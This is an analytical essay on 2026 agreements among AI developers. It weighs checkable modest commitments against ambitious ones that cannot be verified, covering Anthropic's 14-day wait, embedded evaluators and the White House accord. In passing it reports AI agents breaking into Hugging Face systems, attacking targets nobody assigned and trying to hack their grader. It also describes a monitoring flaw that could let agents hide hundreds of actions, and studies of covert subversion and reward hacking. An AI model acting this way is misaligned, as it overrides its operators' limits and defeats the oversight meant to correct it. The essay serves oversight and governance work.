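# Weak but checkable agreements among AI developers, compared with ambitious ones that cannot be verified

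## The choice between a deal that can be checked and a deal that asks for more

Agreements among AI developers limit what rival companies build, how fast they build it or what they use it for. The most important parties are the frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Those who draft such agreements tend to face a trade-off, because outsiders can often check modest terms, while terms that would change a great deal usually require each company to trust its rivals to comply. People who worry about the dangers of AI disagree about which kind of agreement to sign first, and some of them think that signing the modest kind does harm.

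In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), made one promise of each kind. The modest one was that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it in research on making future models more capable. Such help is already substantial, since Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that its model Claude writes more than 80% of the company's merged code. In the larger promise, Amodei wrote that he thinks it possible to build AI safely, and added in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

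OpenAI's managers know when Anthropic releases a model, but they do not know what day training ended or what work the model did in the following fortnight. Someone inside Anthropic with access to its logs could find out both, and would know what to look for, because the promise specifies an event, a number of days and a forbidden use. One weakness is that Anthropic may still use the new model for security and safety research during the wait, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), and some research plausibly serves both safety and capability. Still, spending the model's first week tuning the next model's training would be a clear breach.

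The same person would have almost nothing to look for when checking the promise to stop, because its trigger is a change of belief among Anthropic's leaders. If the company carries on, its leaders may still think they can build AI safely, or they may have quietly stopped thinking so and broken the promise. A rival could watch for years without learning which. Yet this is by far the bigger promise, because Anthropic would give up its main business by keeping it, whereas the waiting period only makes the company go without one model's help with one kind of work for two weeks.

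### Depth and checkability

Depth is how far an agreement makes its parties depart from what they would have done without it, so a strict-sounding rule is shallow if every signatory already meant to follow it. Verification is the process by which one party, or a third party acting for it, gains evidence that another is keeping a term. A term is checkable if a breach would probably be discovered by means that exist now and that the parties accept. Inspectors with free access to every data centre might catch almost any breach, but a term that depends on them is not checkable while companies refuse to let them in. The detection probability, written *p*, is the chance that a breach is discovered within a given period.

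Depth and checkability vary separately, which gives four kinds of term.

| | A breach would probably come to light | A breach would probably stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Shallow** | A 14-day wait before a new model works on its successors, with an outside assessor reading the logs | A pledge to establish standards and best practices |
| **Deep** | A common capability limit that no developer crosses until monitoring improves (checkable only in part so far) | A promise to stop if development becomes unsafe |

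The pledge about standards comes from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Donald Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed in September 2026. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* noted that Trump called the accord "morally binding" rather than legally enforceable. A promise that cannot be enforced can still be checked if others can see whether the company keeps it. This pledge is hard to check because it is so vague that nobody can say on which day, or by what act, a company would have broken it.

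OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a common limit on AI development, but nobody has signed such an agreement. *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (Rosario, 2026) reported that he wants developers to commit to thresholds that they will not cross until they can better understand and monitor what their models do. He would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text (lower is better). By OpenAI's figures, GPT-3.5 had a log perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 had 0.91, and Pachocki expects new capabilities to appear somewhere between 0.68 and 0.7. Infobae's *OpenAI propuso que las grandes empresas de IA acuerden límites comunes* (2026) listed three gaps in the proposal: Pachocki did not say where the first limit should lie, each company measures perplexity on different data, and step-by-step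 reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. A developer could therefore comply with a contractual perplexity limit and still build a much more powerful model.

So the most desirable of the four kinds is also the least ready, and in practice negotiators mostly choose between shallow terms that they can check and deep terms that they can't. One reason is that everyone can see release dates and published documents, while training runs and internal uses of a model are hidden inside the company. Even a model's makers find it hard to tell whether it actually pursues what they intend. Another reason is that the more a company gives up under a term, the more it gains by secretly breaking it, so a deep term needs a higher *p* than a shallow one to be equally safe to rely on.

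Demanding terms are usually harder to check, but not always. Lengthening a required wait from 14 days to six months does not change the act an assessor must look for. A complete halt to an activity may even be easier to police than a partial one, because the assessor does not have to argue about which part was permitted. Much of the dispute is about how many demanding terms are this easy to check.

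### Why rivals want assurance at all

In July 2026, employees of several frontier developers published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The version on its website had signatures from 1,171 employees. They worried that AI systems would soon automate AI research, and that capabilities would then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a slowdown would need, but did not call for a slowdown itself. They cited "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" as the reason for their request. "Pacing" in the title means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up.

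OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement as companies, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. People who shared the fear still disagreed about the remedy. Danny Sawyer of Google signed although he thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. He preferred a planned approach to a panicked one.

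Assurance that a rival will slow down can be enough to make a company in this position slow down too. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of two developers values a world in which both slow down at 3 and a world in which both race at 2. Racing while the other slows is worth 2.5, and slowing alone is worth 0. A developer that expects its rival to slow with probability *q* gets 3*q* on average from slowing and 2.5*q* + 2(1 − *q*) from racing, so it does better by slowing only if *q* is above 0.8. At *q* = 0.6 it races, although it would prefer that both slowed. Evidence that raises *q* to 0.9 leads it to slow without any fine or threat. But if racing alone were worth 4, no value of *q* would be high enough, and the deal would need penalties as well as evidence.

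It is uncertain which of these cases describes the real companies. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) refers to outside experts who seem to have something like the milder case in mind. They said that no company can credibly slow down alone, and that the developers want a neutral party that can confirm a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules.

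### The case for starting small, and the case against

The argument for modest, checkable terms is that if companies will slow down only when they can see others doing the same, someone has to build the means of checking. Companies are more likely to admit inspectors when an agreement asks little of them. Keeping that agreement then produces trained assessors, working access and a record of compliance, which make a stricter agreement easier to reach and a retreat harder. This process is known as a ratchet. An ambitious agreement that nobody can check produces none of these, and the first rumour of cheating may end it.

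Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), begins with a step that one company could take alone, the embedded evaluator (an outside assessor who works inside a developer with continuing access to its models, records and staff). He called this the key to verifying any later commitment on pace. Coordination among companies and then among governments would follow, though not necessarily in strict order. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, in a comment that Mowshowitz reproduced, likewise wanted to start with openness about training and internal use of models and build up to verifiable international coordination. Mowshowitz defended the July statement's soft wording, arguing that the word "stop" would have lost many signatures. He favored getting people to agree to what is necessary first and worrying later about whether it is sufficient.

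Karnofsky (2024) made an earlier version of the argument in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*. He compared companies' early safety commitments to the first release of a software product, which the maker puts out imperfect and then improves. This supports starting with imperfect commitments, but not the claim that they should be checkable, since by his own description the ones he had in mind were often vague.

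The closest comparable dispute in 2025 was over legislation. Anton Leicht and Dean Ball urged AI safety advocates to accept a federal law on frontier AI in exchange for broad limits on state laws, because Leicht expected the advocates' bargaining position to weaken. Shakeel Hashim replied in Transformer's *A deal not worth making* that the advocates were negotiating from strength and would lose their allies if they accepted. He also wanted a law passed soon, but disagreed about how much to concede for it.

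Another serious objection to weak deals is that they can create false assurance, meaning more confidence in safety than the evidence from a check supports. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticises a scheme in which a company may deploy a model only after persuading outside auditors that it is safe. He argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. He expects that auditors would therefore rely on judgement, under commercial pressure to approve, and that companies would carry on dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval".

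Westover also expects such a scheme to discourage companies from running some evaluations, structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do, because a test that exposes bad behaviour could halt a product. The worry may extend to alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. If a company's standing depends on passing certain tests, its best people may gradually move from this research to work on the tests. A modest measure can also make a stronger one less likely to be adopted, an effect known as crowding out.

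Other critics object mainly that the proposals are too modest. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI said that Amodei's proposals would not stop progress from accelerating dramatically, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). The article also quoted Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who have a bill to ban superintelligent AI outright. The camps overlap, since Mowshowitz had praised the July statement as a first step but wrote in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that the standard Anthropic holds up for others to match is "still woefully inadequate".

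### Does anyone defend ambition that nobody can check?

No prominent critic in the 2025 and 2026 debate appears to argue that an ambitious promise is better because it rests on trust, or even that trust would be enough. Westover wants terms with visible limits: a rule that no model less than six months old may work on AI research, a cap on the computing power that companies spend on such research (at zero, or at a tenth of its level at the end of 2026), and an international ban if governments can agree on one. He criticizes bare promises as strongly as weak audits, and writes that a company is difficult to believe when it says it will stop once things become dangerous. Ideally, he would have a competent body continuously decide how much AI research is wise, but he concedes that this "isn't feasible to agree on or legislate".

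Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, comes closest to preferring the more demanding but vaguer standard. In remarks reported in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she argued that pacing is about developers giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety bars, and that a fixed delay misses the point. But she allowed that companies might do this because they had to, so she was not simply asking people to trust them.

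Companies do make ambitious commitments that cannot be verified. Anthropic once pledged not to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance, but dropped the pledge in February 2026. Fortune (2026) quoted Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as saying that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop while competitors pressed ahead. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, by June the company would pause only if its frontier competitors verifiably did the same. In November, Amodei said "we would stop", without making this conditional on what rivals did.

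Most of the current disagreement is therefore about timing. Critics of modest deals would spend the next months pressing for terms that are both ambitious and verified, while supporters would spend that time putting modest terms into force. If companies sign an ambitious agreement before anyone has built the means to verify it, others will have to trust the companies to comply until those means exist.

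### What the disagreement turns on

The choice between the two kinds of deal depends largely on whether a small restraint brings a small benefit or none. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks it brings little or no benefit. He compares it to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows down from 90 km/h when he ought to stop the car. Amodei's September essay implies that the benefit grows with the restraint, and that an extra year or two spent on alignment would greatly reduce the risk.

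Häggström supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models follow once AI starts to improve itself in earnest. The promised 14-day wait would then add up to 84 days over six generations, and the true delay would be shorter because older models and human researchers would keep working in the meantime. That is less than a quarter of the least time Amodei hoped to gain. On the same assumptions, the 60 to 90 days that he wants a law to require would add up to between 12 and 18 months. Even someone who believes in graded benefits should therefore value the present promise mainly for what it might become.

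Small deals might grow over time. Amodei has said that Anthropic may lengthen the wait, The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. But commitments can also shrink, as happened when the company dropped the pledge in February.

A small deal could also displace stricter legislation. Charlie Bullock of LawAI agreed with much of Amodei's November essay, but pointed out that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted would have overridden some state laws and narrowed the government's power to block dangerous models. Modest promises could keep a stricter law from reaching a vote by persuading legislators that the problem is being handled, or make that law easier to pass by showing them that inspection works.

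## What AI developers have promised since 2023, and what became of it

Since 2023, AI developers' promises have ranged from a fifth of a company's computing power to a two-week wait. Most of the early promises were broad, and outsiders had little way to check them. Those of autumn 2026 are narrower, and some bring outside assessors into the companies' offices.

### The White House commitments of July 2023

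In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Nine more companies signed over the next year. They agreed, among other things, to let people inside and outside the company test models before release, to share information about risks, and to invest in "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" for the weights of unreleased models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who copies them can run the model.

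The text did not say how much a company had to spend or who would check. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments to grade all 16 companies on what each had publicly disclosed about its conduct. The average score was just over 50%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. On the security of model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

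The 17% mostly measures how little outsiders could find out, so the zeros do not prove that 11 companies left their weights unguarded. A company that spent heavily on security but published nothing about it would score the same as one that spent nothing, and companies have good reasons not to publish details that could help thieves. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies disclose how they meet each commitment, in a form that others can verify. Companies can't safely publish all of their security details, so someone trustworthy would have to check the rest in private.

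### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In the same month, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years. Compute means computing power, the main thing an AI research team needs besides people.

OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the compute the company had secured by July 2023, but did not disclose the total, so nobody outside knew how much compute it had promised. It also did not say when in the four years the team would get its share. OpenAI could have given the team very little until 2027 and still claimed to be on course.

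The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get compute. Fortune reported that month, citing about six people who knew the team's work, that its budget never came close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for more. The promise can reasonably be counted as broken, but the evidence is the word of former staff, and it came ten months after the promise.

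### Seoul, and Anthropic's promise to pause

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to state what level of risk the company would find intolerable. Each company also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below that level.

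Anyone can check whether a company has published a document. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, counted 12 companies with published safety policies in 2025, including some that had not attended the Seoul summit. Elon Musk's company xAI produced a draft by the deadline and a final version six months later. A delay in publishing can also embarrass a company. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments because it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and took more than a month to publish detailed safety information. Google said it was keeping its commitments.

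The promise not to develop a dangerous model is much harder to check. Each company sets its own limits and tests its own models against them, so an outsider could prove a breach only if the company published results showing that it had exceeded its own limits.

Anthropic had already made a similar promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It would pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind what the models could do. The policy was more specific than most because it described levels of capability and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic dropped the promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Besides Kaplan's remark that stopping alone would help nobody, the company argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their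 ability to do safety research.

This is the reasoning of a company that sees almost no value in slowing down alone, as in the earlier example of the two developers. Inspectors at Anthropic would not have changed that reasoning, because the company's stated worry was about its rivals, but inspectors at the rivals might have if the rivals had been willing to pause too. A company under commercial pressure would have given this reason whether or not it was the real one. But Anthropic withdrew the promise openly, so undetected cheating played no part in this failure.

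### Two pledges in one day

Amodei published his first pacing essay on 12 September 2026, after a summer of incidents. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Amodei wrote that the agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded them. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

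By then some companies had temporarily slowed parts of their work. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that this was a good first step, but he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

In his essay, Amodei promised that Anthropic would give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would verify that the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess its finished models and how it trained them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same kind of access on the same day.

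Nobody had forced Altman to do this. Amodei explains this kind of copying as a "Race to the Top". When people join Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done so. He may well be right, but copying a pledge is far easier than carrying it out. The phrase "employee-like" was also vague. An employee can read internal messages and ask colleagues awkward questions in person, and either company could decide later how much of that to allow an evaluator.

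### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Both companies signed a weaker pledge before either had announced how it would carry out its earlier one. On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed for his company, according to The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*. The document is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

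Each company agreed to four "layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. The text mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and says that the controls must keep models from hacking into systems "in unintended ways".
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls are working and that the company fixes any problems.
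3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They accepted that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

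An outsider can check whether a company has hired an auditor and set up a board committee, provided that the company names them. It is much harder to check whether the internal controls are "robust", as the text puts it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or a single method of testing. Two companies could therefore both report passing very different tests.

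People disagree about whether a company should choose its own auditor. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* counts this as a strength because it avoids the usual problems of government licensing. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that experts consulted by Reuters worried it threatens the auditors' independence. The Cato Institute also says the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, might be able to punish a company for breaking a public commitment. If so, the accord might have more force than its voluntary status suggests, although the commission would first need evidence of a breach.

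The accord provides for much less than employee-like access. It does not specify what the external auditor may see or whether the auditor's findings will be public. Under the published wording, a company could comply by hiring an auditor whose report only its own board reads.

### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six people from METR had started work inside the company. They have company computers, office space and about the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

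METR still cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of how Anthropic builds its models (their architecture). Anthropic is worried about sharing the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reported that the company says it will generally try to share such details after an internal review if the stakes justify it. The rest of METR, including staff who work with Anthropic on other projects, cannot see what the six evaluators are doing.

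The most valuable term is probably the one that lets METR publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without a company veto. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories that it set beforehand. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information, so readers can at least learn that something is missing and whether METR objects.

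Anthropic did not offer these terms at first. According to CNA, Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared exposing trade secrets, but Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. The day before the announcement, METR had proposed that all developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and disclose any redactions and limits on access.

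Other assessors have weaker rights at Anthropic, which has set up three levels of access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is at the lowest level. It is reviewing one chapter of the company's August risk report and needs approval to publish. Assessors at the middle level get more information and can publish without permission. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), only METR has the top level so far.

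Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs welcomed the arrangement but said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic had compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Krell replied that large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience behind them. He expects METR's people to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. This is a good argument against treating METR's presence as a general guarantee of safety, but a weaker one against using METR to check a specific promise, because six people have enough time for a task such as looking up a date in a log.

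### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI had tried a smaller arrangement from 21 July to 11 August, when METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents. Staff accompanied them on site, and the devices they used never left the building. The researchers found several vulnerabilities, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public received only a broad summary, in which the researchers could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI said it had fixed the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

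On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It said they would get some of the same resources as its own researchers, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved versions of models from partway through training. Each assessor's access depends on its task.

Apollo Research will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months, much longer than outside testers usually get. Some have had less than a week with a model before its release, and others have had no time with it. The team will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. They will look for signs of subversion in the incentives that training creates, the models' behaviour in tests, and their use inside the company. They will also examine whether the reasoning behind such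 behaviour would be detectable.

Apollo's access is limited to the models, periods and claims it has agreed on with OpenAI. The company can withhold information for technical or security reasons or to protect its intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unflattering, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names.

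A further rule covers what Apollo learns in conversation. If an engineer mentioned that somebody had switched off a monitoring tool for a weekend, for example, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it (an "attestation") or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how this limited its conclusions. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes these terms from Apollo's announcement. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion.

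Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will send staff to OpenAI for six weeks from early December. They will review the tests that OpenAI uses to catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted. They can use a handful of models, including at least one unreleased model, and can read the models' raw reasoning. Transluce said in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it would accept no payment and that OpenAI must approve each person it sends. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

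The biggest restriction on Transluce is that it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are often the ones outsiders know least about. A board committee at the OpenAI Foundation will receive the complete, unredacted findings, so someone other than the company's managers will see them. But if an unreleased model behaved badly, neither the public nor a rival deciding whether to trust OpenAI would read about it in Transluce's report.

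METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for doing well. METR can set its own priorities within that run. The two have also provisionally agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs. It will publish some of what it learns, but the main readers of its findings will be OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's arrangement looked a lot like contract work.

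### Is this the access that Altman promised?

Three days before OpenAI's announcement, Transluce, one of the assessors, wrote that its access "is not comparable to" employee-level or employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four really seemed able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, NPR, republished by Boise State Public Radio, 2026). None of the assessors could read Slack, which OpenAI's staff use to message each other. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

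This last rule seems especially damaging because it means OpenAI will hear about the contact first, and people who have noticed something wrong at work are often reluctant to say so in front of their employer.

Tomek Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI later fired him and two other employees who worked on safety. The three said they were worried the company was retreating from its promise, and Korbak called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". He may have a grievance about being fired, but the terms the assessors published support his description.

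OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list and can use a set process to get statements from OpenAI about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use".

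All of this may be true, and the four assessments may prove very useful, but that does not address the complaint that OpenAI did not deliver what Altman promised. OpenAI's announcement instead said that the agreements support its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz thought this plausible but noticed that OpenAI had not mentioned Altman's pledge. So by signing the weaker accord, OpenAI gained a standard it could truthfully say it was meeting. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment with broader access in early 2027, which will test whether OpenAI meant what it said about deepening the relationships.

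### A two-week wait and a delayed training run

On 30 November, Amodei published his second pacing essay, in which he promised the 14-day wait. He also announced that Anthropic is delaying pretraining for its next main model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data.

Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed training its next generation of models because it had decided to require better security and alignment first, not because of a safety incident. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), the company has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to safety, security and compliance work, and is moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller-scale research continues, which Amodei admits will make up for some of the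 lost time. He said that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its security by January.

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, asked how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the delay had happened, since outsiders had never seen the original start date and would not see the new one. Anthropic also decides for itself when its security is good enough to begin.

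Some evidence predates the essay, however. On 26 October, while preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic told US regulators in a filing that it had recently decided to delay pretraining "for more than a month". A false statement in such a filing can have legal consequences, so even Tech Trenches believed that the company had delayed something. But the filing also shows that Anthropic had made the decision at least five weeks before Amodei presented it as a step towards pacing, and that investors had already read about it as a business risk.

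METR's team can confirm the delay better than any outsider. The start date of a training run is not part of a model's architecture, and in September Amodei gave embedded evaluators the job, among others, of checking that the company keeps its commitments. If METR reported in January that the run had begun on a certain day, rivals would have good evidence of the new date, though they might still doubt the original date.

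The waiting period depends even more on METR, because Anthropic decides which projects count as safety research and are therefore exempt. An evaluator could see from the logs that a team had used the new model on the third day, but might have to judge whether the team's project was safety research. A company in a hurry would have a reason to classify borderline projects as exempt.

Amodei wants a law that makes every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days, roughly four to six times as long as Anthropic's voluntary wait. It would also require embedded evaluators and have government bodies or licensed auditors test the models, so every company would have people to do the checking. At present only Anthropic is waiting. Altman and Brockman published their own statement a few hours after the essay, but they proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans AI systems could become and did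 not commit OpenAI to a wait.

### The record so far

The table covers the main promises as they stood in early December 2026. The depth ratings are rough judgements of how much each promise would change a company's behaviour.

| Promise | Depth | Could an outsider check it? | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Shallow to moderate | Partly, from what companies published; hardly at all for the security of weights | Partly, as far as anyone can see |
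| A fifth of OpenAI's compute for superalignment, July 2023 | Deep | No | No, according to former staff |
| Anthropic's promise to pause without adequate safeguards, September 2023 | Deep | Only partly | Withdrawn in February 2026 |
| Seoul: publish a safety framework, May 2024 | Shallow | Yes | By many companies, some of them late |
| Seoul: do not develop a model above the company's own risk limit, May 2024 | Deep | Hardly | Unknown |
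| Anthropic's employee-like access for evaluators, September 2026 | Moderate | Yes, from the evaluators' terms and reports | Largely, so far |
| OpenAI's employee-like access for evaluators, September 2026 | Moderate | Yes, from the assessors' terms and reports | Not yet |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Shallow | Partly | Too early to tell; OpenAI and Anthropic have outside assessors |
| Anthropic's delayed pretraining run, November 2026 | Moderate | Through METR, and partly from the October filing | Under way |
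| Anthropic's 14-day wait, November 2026 | Shallow | Only through METR | Too early to tell |

The ambitious promises have done badly, but none of them was easy to check, so this record doesn't show whether they failed because they were so ambitious or because so few people were checking. An ambitious promise with good verification would help distinguish these explanations, but no developer has made one.

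The promises also differ in age, which can make the newer ones look far more reliable even if they are no better. If every promise, checkable or not, had a 3% chance of failing each month, a promise would have about a 41% chance of lasting 29 months, which is how long Anthropic's promise to pause survived. It would have a 94% chance of lasting two months, and METR has not yet been inside Anthropic for that long. The table's ten rows also contain fewer than ten independent pieces of evidence, because the table relies heavily on two companies whose leaders watch and copy each other.

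Altman's pledge is a counterexample to the claim that companies keep the promises that outsiders can check, since it was fairly easy to check and OpenAI has not met it. But the shortfall came to light in about two months, in a statement by one of the assessors, while the shortage of compute for OpenAI's superalignment team took ten months to become public and did so only because people resigned. With just two cases, this difference may be luck. If it isn't, checking has so far given outsiders earlier knowledge of a broken promise, and it is up to rivals, legislators and customers to penalize the company for it.

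## Which promises can be checked now, and at what cost

Evaluators recorded what they could and couldn't see, which is how outsiders learned that OpenAI had fallen short on giving them access. Few promises leave evidence that clear. To check a term, someone needs evidence, such as a log or a building, and a way to examine it, with or without permission. The evidence also has to look different when the company cheats. A meter can show a jump in a data centre's electricity use, but the cause could be a forbidden training run or a week of heavy customer use.

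| Term | What there is to look at | What makes a breach hard to recognize | Checkable now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers of AI chips and large data centres | Chips, buildings, power lines | From outside, an AI data centre looks like any other | Yes, if inspectors may enter |
| Size of a declared training run | Logs, saved copies of the model, power use | Serving customers uses the same chips | Partly |
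| Publishing test results | The publication | A good result may come from a weak test | Yes for publication, hardly for accuracy |
| A wait before using a new model internally | Usage logs | Exempt safety work resembles other research | Only from inside |
| Staff and computing for safety | Payroll and computing records | Some work serves both safety and capability | Partly, by audit |
| Pace of research | Computing spent on experiments | A good idea may need very little computing | Hardly |
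| Quality of alignment work | Papers, code, staff | Honest failure resembles neglect | No |
| Intentions | Almost nothing | Companies can change their minds honestly | No |

A deadline can make a vague term easier to check. The White House accord had no deadline in September, but on 3 December the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. In January anyone can ask each company who its auditor is, though the deadline won't make the audit itself any easier to judge.

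According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), to trust a company's test results, a rival would also need to know that the company tested the right model, that the process was secure for both sides, and that the test was effective. Scher and Thiergart think the first two problems are nearly solved in theory for basic tests. The third depends on a science of evaluation that is still in its early stages.

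METR cannot fully check Anthropic's 14-day wait by looking up a date in the company's logs, because the logs cover only the computing that Anthropic records. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that checking a wait of this kind means accounting for all of a company's computing, because the new model could be running on unmonitored machines. A company could also get around the wait by releasing the new model to customers and bringing the research the model does for them back in-house, or by using a rival's new model.

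Lifland wants companies to report regularly how much computing power goes to AI research, safety research and outside customers, and independent auditors to check the figures. If OpenAI had done this since 2023, outsiders could have seen whether its superalignment team was getting the fifth of computing power it was promised. The auditors would still have to decide what counts as safety research.

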